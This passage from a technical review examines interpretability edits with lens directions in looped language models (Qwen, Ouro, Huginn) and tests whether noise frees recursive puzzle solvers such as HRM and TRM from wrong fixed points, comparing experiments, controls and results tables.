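| Capacity | words readable from a list | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Dual task | concepts still readable, of 21 | 6 | 17 | 7 |

The first five edit the state. Most of the others change the prompt and use the lens to read the state, so they provide weaker evidence about what produces the answer.

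Qwen's 42% on flexible generalisation is close to the 40% that Gurnee and colleagues reported, but other results differ widely. Measured capacity was about 25 words in the original work and under 3 in all three models here. Counting capacity by rebuilding each state from a few lens directions roughly doubled the figures for Ouro and Huginn and nearly tripled Qwen's. Wang and Reid conclude that the measure reflects how much the lens can extract rather than how much the model holds.

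Some of Huginn's low scores reflect questions it can't answer even without an edit, because an edit can't redirect reasoning that the model doesn't carry out. Unedited, Huginn answers only 28% of the two-hop questions and 44% of the flexible-generalisation questions, compared with 48% and 66% for Ouro.

### Why one pass is often not enough in Ouro

The flexible-generalisation experiment swaps a concept that the model needs for its answer but doesn't have to output. For example, one could swap Italy for France in a question about a capital and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Wang and Reid ran 192 such trials, 48 in each of four categories, and varied the passes in which they held the swap in place:

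| Passes edited in Ouro | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 (25%) |
| 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 (7%) |

Editing only the third pass changed 29% of answers. From these totals, Wang and Reid conclude that an edit must cover every remaining pass.

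They also tracked how the output head ranked the original answer and the new one at the end of each pass. When an edit to pass 2 alone failed, it had usually worked at first, but the model had time to undo it in later passes. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of pass 2, then fell to 44 by the end of pass 4, while the original answer returned to first place. When an edit to pass 4 alone failed, the original answer had already settled in first place before the pass began, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

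The advantage of repeated edits comes almost entirely from months and animals. For countries, editing one pass changed 30 or 31 answers, almost as many as the 33 from editing all three. Wang and Reid point out that the directions for different countries are well separated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36, while those for months overlap more, at 0.67. But the figure for animals is 0.39, close to that for countries, so overlap doesn't explain why animals need repeated edits.

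Doubling the strength of the edit reduced the number of changed answers from 73 to 14, and in Huginn from 25 to 2. A linear estimate predicts that doubling the edit will double its effect, so the stronger edit was clearly outside the range where the derivative is a useful guide. Someone who tested only the stronger edit might have concluded that the directions were irrelevant.

### Why only the last steps matter in Huginn

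Wang and Reid edited the stretches of Huginn's run that the last three of their four lenses cover. Editing all three stretches changed 25 answers. Editing only the last stretch also changed 25, with the same count in every category, while editing only the second-to-last changed 5.

They attribute this to the short reach of each lens, since a direction's effect is known only near the target for which it was computed. That may be part of the reason, but Huginn's later steps may also undo the edit. The second-to-last stretch has its own lens, whose direction is valid there, and its Jacobians nearly match those of other stretches. The edit could therefore change the state as intended and then fade over the following steps. Measuring the distance between the edited and unedited states after each later step would show whether this happens.

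### One direction or ten

In the removal tests, Wang and Reid took questions each model had answered correctly and counted how many answers stayed correct. The early edit below covers only pass 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last stretch in Huginn.

| Removed from the state | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the concept in the question | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| The same, early edit only | – | 100% | 100% |
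| Direction of the answer word | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| Direction of an unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten main directions of each state | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| The same, early edit only | – | 14% | 96% |
| Directions of ten random words | 97% | 88% | 93% |

Removing the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer, so the damage depends on which direction is removed. This is good evidence that the directions matter to the answers. The evidence is strongest for the direction of the concept in the question, because the answer word's direction affects that word's score by definition.

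In Ouro, removing the concept's direction during pass 2 changed none of the 42 answers. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions in the same pass, only 6 answers survived, so the first result doesn't show that pass 2 is unnecessary. They infer that later passes can restore one missing direction but not the wider set of concepts around it. Widening the removal hardly changed the result in Huginn, where 27 of 28 answers survived when it covered only the second-to-last stretch.

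Removing the ten chosen directions may have done more damage than the control because they made up a larger part of the state. The procedure picks the word directions that best reconstruct each state, while the control removes the directions of ten random words, which may barely be present. Consistent with this, the damage was largest in Ouro, where up to 50 chosen directions account for 21.5% of the variation in the states, smaller in Huginn (10.2%) and smallest in Qwen (4.3%). A control that removes an equal length along other directions would show how much of the effect is specific to these concepts.

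### Changing a word the model was about to say

In Huginn, results differed most between verbal report and introspection. For verbal report, Wang and Reid took a concept that the model had already computed and was about to output, and swapped it for another. The new word reached the top five in 124 of 126 trials. For introspection, they added a concept unrelated to what the model was computing and asked it what it was thinking of. None of the 97 concepts reached even the top 100, though the strongest additions improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258.

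The added concept was Ouro's top answer in 31% of cases. The rank of "lightning", for instance, rose steadily from 7,524 to 8 as the intervention grew stronger. In Qwen, no added concept ranked higher than 173. Wang and Reid conclude that a model can report new content only if its training applied the output head at every pass, as Ouro's did.

However, the two experiments also differ in where they change the state. The verbal-report swap changes it at every token, including the last one, from which the model predicts its answer. In Huginn, where only late edits work, this is close to changing the output directly. The introspection experiment adds the concept only at the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention must carry it to the end of the prompt before it can affect the answer. The gap between Huginn's 98% on the swap and 0 of 97 on introspection may therefore reflect which tokens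 were changed, as well as whether the content was existing or new. Adding an unrelated concept at the last token would separate these two explanations.

The explanation also rests on one model that succeeded and two that failed, and the three differ in size, architecture and training data. A version of Ouro trained further on reasoning gave the same 31%, but it isn't an independent case because it started from the same weights.

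### Weakening and swapping Huginn's repeated input

If Tokyo is readable through all 16 steps, Huginn may be storing it in the state or recomputing it from the input, which enters at every step. The Jacobians are evidence for recomputing, because the averaged effect of a state in the middle of the loop faded within four or five steps, while the effect of the embedded input was about the same size after any number of steps.

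Wang and Reid multiplied the input by a gain below 1 from a chosen step onwards and left the state unchanged. At a gain of 0.75, the model still gave its usual next token on at least 7 of 8 prompts. At 0.25 or less, it did so on none, even when only the last four steps received the weakened input. When they removed the input from step 8 onwards, the answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 within one step and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

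Huginn never ran without its input during training, so what looks like rapid forgetting may be the loop malfunctioning, as a network can when a state is zeroed.

Swapping the input avoids most of that problem. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word, and replaced one prompt's input with the other's partway through the run. In all 30 combinations of pair, direction and starting step, the output changed to the new prompt's answer, even when the swap came at step 12. The old answer faded within about two steps, and the new one ranked near first within about four.

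The swap is strong evidence that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer, and that an old answer in the state doesn't persist when the input changes. The result resembles that of the small A5 model that restored its own answers after donor patching, except that here the experimenters changed the input and left the state in place. The swap doesn't rule out that Huginn stores something that a conflicting input overwrites, and three pairs are a small sample.

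Kim, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution*, examine how a repeated input drives the state in much smaller models. They choose a reference state for each input and measure how far one step moves the model away from it:

b = (state after one step from the reference) − (reference)

If b isn't zero, the repeated input can keep pushing the state away from that reference point. In one case study, Kim and colleagues started the loop at the reference point and varied the strength of the input signal, and the state's displacement varied with it. Their test shows that the input can steer the state's movement, while the tests in Huginn show that the answer depends on it. Neither result implies the other, and Kim and colleagues prove that the push can help performance on the task, harm it or make no difference.

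They also built a looped model that uses the input only to set the reference and the starting state, so b is always zero. It predicted text on WikiText-103 better than their other looped models at every number of steps they compared. So not every looped language model needs repeated input, although Huginn, which was trained with it, evidently does. Showing that repeated input causes Huginn's kind of recomputation would require training otherwise identical models with and without repeated input and running the swaps on both.

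### What a successful edit validates

A tiny edit can confirm that a Jacobian was computed correctly without showing that it is useful for larger changes. Murphy and Brostow checked their Jacobians for video classifiers against the measured effects of tiny changes, and the two agreed to within about 4 parts in 100,000. For steering, they took directions from one classifier, rotated them into another's coordinates and added them to its state, with each addition about as long as the state itself. The second classifier then chose the intended action on 48% to 68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% when they had fitted the rotation to mismatched actions. Lens directions can thus have specific effects far outside the range in which the derivative is exact, at least in those models.

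The direction for "Paris" is defined as the one that raises the score of "Paris" most, so getting the model to say "Paris" mainly shows that the linear estimate holds for a push large enough to change the output. The flexible-generalisation swaps are more informative because the edit changes one concept and the answer is a different word, so the model must process the new concept further. These swaps show that the direction can redirect the answer, but only the removal experiments give evidence about whether the model needs the direction in a normal run.

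*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, recommends also testing whether an intervention affects unrelated behaviour. Removing an unrelated word's direction, as Wang and Reid did, doesn't test this. It shows only that other directions don't affect the answer being studied. Side effects do occur. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, removing a direction linked to a false answer made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases. The study concludes that the lens is more useful for reading states than for editing them. But its sample is small, 18 of the 25 prompts are in one category, and the swaps in Ouro and Qwen show that editing can work well on other tasks.

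A failed edit or an empty reading is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the lens can't clearly identify a concept whose name takes several tokens, because the lens has one direction per token. Wang and Reid add that it can't detect content that isn't currently influencing the output. In the summoning experiment, for example, the result would be zero even if a concept were present but not influencing the output.

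A successful edit also doesn't show that the model represents the concept along exactly that direction. Murphy and Brostow show that rewriting a state in different coordinates can change the angles between lens directions without changing anything the network computes. Suppose a word's score rises by 3 for each unit of the first number in the state and by 4 for each unit of the second. The score then rises fastest along the direction (3, 4). If we store the first number at ten times its size and have the next layer divide it by ten, the steepest direction becomes (0.3, 4), which lies almost entirely along the second number. The model gives the same outputs, but removing the word's direction would now remove a different part of the state.

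## Can noise show that a model is stuck on a wrong answer?

Adding noise can turn a failed run into a successful one even if the run was not stuck. Being stuck means that the model has settled in the basin of a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer, so no number of further steps would help. A run that was not stuck may have failed only because it needed more steps, and each noisy run is also a fresh attempt at the puzzle.

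### Wrong fixed points in HRM

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's state from segment to segment on Sudoku-Extreme. The error falls smoothly when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single puzzle it usually drops quickly, stays flat for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. They found two kinds of failure, one where the state wanders or oscillates and one where it converges to a fixed point with a wrong answer.

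They also tested whether wrong points attract nearby states. For one puzzle that HRM solved only after staying near a wrong point for a while, they started the model from many states on a plane through the wrong point and the right one. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the right point, but when it started closer to the wrong point, it stayed near that point for many segments or never left.

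This is better evidence than a plot of the original run because it includes states that the run never visited. However, it covers only a two-dimensional slice of a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. The original run also left the wrong point on its own, so it can't have been in that point's basin in the strict sense. It may have passed through a region where the state moves slowly, which for a while looks the same as being in a basin.

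HRM can also leave a correct answer after reaching it. On very easy puzzles, such as a full grid with one row removed, it stayed at the solution only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu fixed this by adding partly solved puzzles to the training data.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, taking the first fixed point it finds, and they raised its accuracy by giving it more guesses. Relabelling the digits to make nine extra versions of each puzzle increased accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, and combining this with ten training checkpoints and the new training data increased it to 96.9%. None of these methods adds noise to the state. They report that pushing the state in arbitrary directions typically made HRM unstable. HRM solved some new puzzles this way, but they found no way to make the pushing work consistently.

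### Local stability and the width of a basin

A fixed point is locally stable if the model returns to it after any sufficiently small push. Researchers test this with the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at that point, which are the factors by which one step multiplies small pushes along certain directions. The largest absolute value among these eigenvalues is called the spectral radius. If it is below 1, every sufficiently small push eventually shrinks toward zero, and if it is above 1, some tiny pushes grow.

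As in the tanh loop earlier, such derivatives contain no information about where the basin ends. Consider the loop

s ← s/2 + s³/(2w²)

The loop has fixed points at 0, w and −w. Its derivative at 0 is 0.5 for any w, but the basin of 0 extends from −w to w. A push of 0.02 away from 0 shrinks to 0.01 in one step and keeps shrinking if w = 1, but grows to 0.05 and then to 0.65 if w = 0.01. Because the two loops have the same Jacobian at 0, distinguishing them requires a finite push.

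Random pushes can make a basin look wider than it is. Suppose the basin ends one unit away in one direction and extends much further in all others. The two states of a typical TRM together contain 99,328 numbers, so a random push must be about 315 units long before its typical component in that direction reaches 1.

Most experiments count how many noisy runs reach the correct answer. This count misses any run that leaves one wrong fixed point and settles on another, so measuring the width of a basin requires checking whether the disturbed run returns to the same state.

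A stable equilibrium is useful as long as it decodes to the right answer. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) proposes a model that is forced to converge to one.

### Noisy runs of TRM

*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* (Efstathiou and Balwani, 2026) reports similar results for TRM on Sudoku-Extreme. Runs separate within the first few steps and descend into local minima that depend on the starting state. Failed runs level off at stable states with high error. Adding noise to the initial answer and making more attempts brought an unmodified TRM close to the best published accuracy.

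*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the state at every segment of up to 100 parallel runs. It then picks one run using TRM's scoring head, a small output layer that estimates whether the whole answer is correct. On Sudoku-Extreme, this raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75% without retraining.

They attribute the gain to runs escaping "bad basins", meaning regions where a run stays for several segments with little change in accuracy. This is looser than the strict definition of a basin, and in their own example of a failure, the run oscillates without converging. When noise was added on that puzzle, 8 of 100 runs reached the correct answer and 92 stayed in the region of the original failure.

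If each run has an 8% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one run solves it is 34% with 5 runs, 88% with 25 and over 99.9% with 100. Repeated runs can therefore solve a puzzle even when almost every run fails. This holds whatever makes the runs differ, so the gain in accuracy can't by itself show that noise frees stuck runs.

### Which controls the experiments include

The best test of the explanation is a set of comparisons on 313 pencil puzzles of five types, including Sudoku. Sghaier and colleagues report these results:

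| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One run without noise, 16 segments | 81.2% |
| One run without noise, 1,600 segments | 83.4% |
| 100 answers sampled from the output probabilities, any correct | 81.5% |
| 100 noisy runs, one picked at random | 80.0% |
| 100 noisy runs, most common answer | 86.2% |
| 100 noisy runs, scoring head's choice | 94.6% |
| 100 noisy runs, any correct | 96.0% |

The run of 1,600 segments takes as much computation as the 100 noisy runs but gains only 2 points. Sampling 100 answers from the output gains almost nothing. This second control matches the number of noisy runs but is weak, because it draws each cell separately and so mostly produces the original answer or an inconsistent grid. A stronger control would give the model 100 coherent attempts without noise. Ren and Liu came close to this in HRM by relabelling the puzzles, which gained 18 points. But relabelling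 also changes the input, and therefore the fixed points.

A randomly chosen noisy run does slightly worse than a run without noise, so at this noise size the harm slightly outweighs the help. If noisy runs succeed 8% of the time on puzzles that TRM otherwise fails, as in the example above, they must fail about 3% of the time on puzzles it otherwise solves. The gain comes from picking the successful runs, which the scoring head does much better than a majority vote.

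Sghaier and colleagues also checked whether noise dislodges correct answers. In a puzzle that requires placing 16 queens on a 16×16 board so that none attacks another, 98.2% of the runs that reached a valid solution kept it through segment 32, despite noise at every segment. This suggests that the basins of correct answers are wide relative to the noise. Without a matching figure for runs that had settled on a wrong answer, we can't tell whether wrong basins are narrower.

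Stronger noise can also make the scoring head less accurate. On Sudoku, raising σ from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the accuracy of the head's selections from 98.5% to 80.0%, while the accuracy of the most common answer stayed within 4 points of its 98.5% peak. The noise therefore mostly harmed the selection rather than the answers. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026) links noise and selection even more closely by adding noise at every low-level update and reweighting the runs with a scoring head. A gain from this combination would be harder to attribute to noise alone.

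Another useful control is to let the scoring head choose among answers that a model produced without noise. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, did this by running TRM for 6,400 segments and choosing from all the answers along the way. They compared this with noisy runs of the same trained models that used 6,400 segments in total. They also replaced the scoring head with a program that recognises any valid solution:

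| Task | 16 segments | Long run, scoring head | Noisy runs, scoring head | Long run, checker | Noisy runs, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 86.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Mazes | 91.6% | 85.1% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Nurikabe | 83.8% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Tapa | 72.8% | 67.7% | 74.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Heyawake | 86.4% | 84.3% | 88.7% | 87.8% | 88.7% |

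When the checker picks the answer, noise beats a long run by at most 1.2 points. When the scoring head picks it, the gap grows to between 4 and 7 points on every task except Sudoku. Much of noise's apparent advantage over extra steps therefore comes from easier selection, probably because the head has to score thousands of answers from a long run but only the final answers of the noisy runs.

The two teams' maze results don't fully agree. When Sghaier and colleagues counted any shortest path as correct, TRM solved 98.0% of mazes in at least one of 100 noisy runs, compared with 90.8% without noise. In Shi and colleagues' tests, noise raised the maze score by less than a point. The teams used separately trained models and may have used different noise settings, so it remains unclear how many failed mazes a model could solve with noise.

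### Many failed runs had not finished

Without noise, TRM is deterministic. If its state is in the basin of a wrong fixed point, it will stay there, so if a longer noiseless run solves a puzzle, the model was never stuck on it. By this standard, at least 87% of the Sudoku failures in the table were unfinished runs. The maze failures fit the hypothesis that the model is stuck much better, because extra steps solved almost none of them.

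Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, tested TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus. Extending its run from 16 segments to 512 increased the share of solved puzzles from 59.2% to 87.5% in a version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% in a version without it. Both versions later solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles that were unsolved at segment 16.

On most of the remaining puzzles, the model's state kept moving through segment 512, whereas solved runs settled soon after reaching the solution. Persistent failures on these puzzles therefore don't typically settle within 512 segments, though they might later.

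Krishna and colleagues' measurements also bear on the claim that the model guesses. In the attention version, z_H changed more at the solving segment than at any earlier one in 99.3% of the puzzles that took more than 16 segments, while z_L did so in only 35%. The answer state, z_H, does jump, as Ren and Liu's account suggests, but z_L may have been making gradual progress beforehand.

Shi and colleagues found runs that had almost stopped changing on wrong answers. They call a state a near-fixed point if it changes by no more than 2.5 parts in a million per segment over 16 segments, and locally stable if its estimated spectral radius is below 0.95. Other wrong runs cycled or kept moving irregularly, and some runs gave a correct answer while the state was still moving, so whether a state has settled does not determine whether its answer is right.

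Their strongest evidence for wrong attracting points comes from changing the input instead of the state. At one wrong near-fixed point in a Sudoku, they entered a tentative digit as if it were a clue. The relative change per segment rose from 0.00000024 to 0.225, and the model then reached the correct solution from the same state. In small models trained on 4×4 Sudokus, they also proved with computer assistance that gradually changing the input can make a wrong attracting fixed point merge with an unstable one and disappear, so wrong attracting points exist in at least those models.

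### Noise helps most before the run settles

Shi and colleagues saved the states of failed runs, added random noise and continued the runs. None recovered at any noise size they tried, although noise should help even this late if it works by knocking a settled run out of its basin. Adding noise to the fresh starting state instead rescued substantially more puzzles. Pushes in directions chosen using the correct answer also rescued some failures that random noise didn't.

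In another test, they added noise to z_H at different segments of failed Sudoku runs, with 16 draws each and 64 further segments to recover. The chance of recovery fell sharply after only two segments. This happened both in runs that ended near a wrong fixed point and in runs that kept moving, so failing to recover from noise doesn't show that a run has settled.

Sghaier and colleagues also found that early noise works better than late noise. With 25 runs per pencil puzzle, noise only at the start led to at least one correct answer on 93.6% of puzzles, close to the 94.4% for noise at every segment. Noise only in the second half of the run reached 85.9%. Late noise did worse partly because it left the model less time to use the disturbance, but Shi and colleagues allowed 64 segments in their test and still found a steep decline.

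Together, these results suggest that noise works mainly by sending the run down a different path from the start. If so, most of the 8 successful runs in Sghaier and colleagues' example may have avoided the bad region rather than escaped from it.

### Lyapunov measures

Researchers can also estimate the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, described earlier for Jacobians, from two actual runs. Krishna and colleagues push the state by 1/10,000 of its length, continue for k segments and compute

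λ = (1/k) · ln( final separation / initial separation )

Shi and colleagues use a variant that resets the separation to its original size after every segment, which keeps it small enough to measure local behaviour.

The result depends on the direction of the push and on k, the number of segments over which its growth is measured. In the version with attention, a push in the most sensitive direction at a solved state first grew about 28-fold, but after 16 segments it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size, so λ, the average log growth per segment, is about −0.14. In the version without attention, such a push was 1.91 times its original size after 16 segments, so λ is about +0.04.

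A disturbance can grow at first even if every eigenvalue is well below 1. Suppose one step turns the state (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but adding 1 to b changes the next state by about 10. After ten steps, the change has shrunk to about 0.2. Krishna and colleagues did not test whether this mechanism explains their results, but the example shows why the largest one-step stretch can't replace the spectral radius as a test of stability.

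### Why wrong runs can be more sensitive

In Krishna and colleagues' attention model, unsolved runs are far more sensitive than solved ones. At segment 16, the median stretch in the most sensitive direction was 26 for puzzles already solved and 529 for those that stayed unsolved through segment 512. The median stretch in the direction the state was already moving was 0.83 for the solved puzzles and 3.44 for the unsolved ones.

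Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, also found that noise moved the hidden states further in wrong runs than in correct ones. They tested CODI and COCONUT, two language models based on GPT-2 small that reason by feeding a hidden state back as the next input, six times per question, instead of writing out the steps. They added Gaussian noise to the embedded text of school maths problems and measured how far the hidden states moved, relative to their length. They found the difference at noise of 0.01 and 0.1, in versions of both models with extra supervision of the hidden steps, but don't report it for noise of 1.0.

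The claim that wrong runs rest in stable states describes only some failures, so these results can be consistent with it, even though a run deep inside a wide basin should hardly respond to small noise. If most wrong runs are still moving, as in Krishna and colleagues' Sudoku runs, wrong runs will be more sensitive on average even if a minority have settled. A run in a locally stable state near the edge of its basin can also respond strongly to noise large enough to push it out of the basin.

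The language models also differ from HRM and TRM in ways that could produce the ordering without any fixed points. Their six steps leave little time to settle. Each hidden step also joins a growing sequence that later steps can read, so the model isn't updating a single state under a fixed input. Noise in the question changes the problem itself, so even a model that settles perfectly on each input could settle somewhere else. By contrast, noise in TRM's state leaves the puzzle unchanged, so every low-level update can still use it to correct the run.

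Difficulty may also explain part of the difference. The model is more likely to get harder questions wrong, and noise may disturb its runs on them more easily. Comparing correct and wrong runs on questions of similar length and difficulty would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of being wrong.

Duraipandian and colleagues also use a Lyapunov measure that needs no disturbance, the logarithm of the ratio between successive step sizes. For CODI it is negative at every step, meaning the steps keep shrinking, and they describe this as a stable attractor. For the standard COCONUT it has a positive peak at the third step. But Krishna and colleagues point out that the ratio of successive updates approximates the stretch along the direction the model is moving. In solved TRM runs, that stretch is usually below 1 while another direction expands about 27-fold. Shrinking steps are therefore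 not enough to establish that CODI would recover from a disturbance.

A more direct test for TRM would take failed runs whose states had settled and add noise of increasing size. Counting how many return to the same wrong state, move to another wrong state, or reach the solution would measure the width of the basin separately from the chance of success. Repeating the test on settled correct runs would show whether noise dislodges wrong answers more easily than correct ones.
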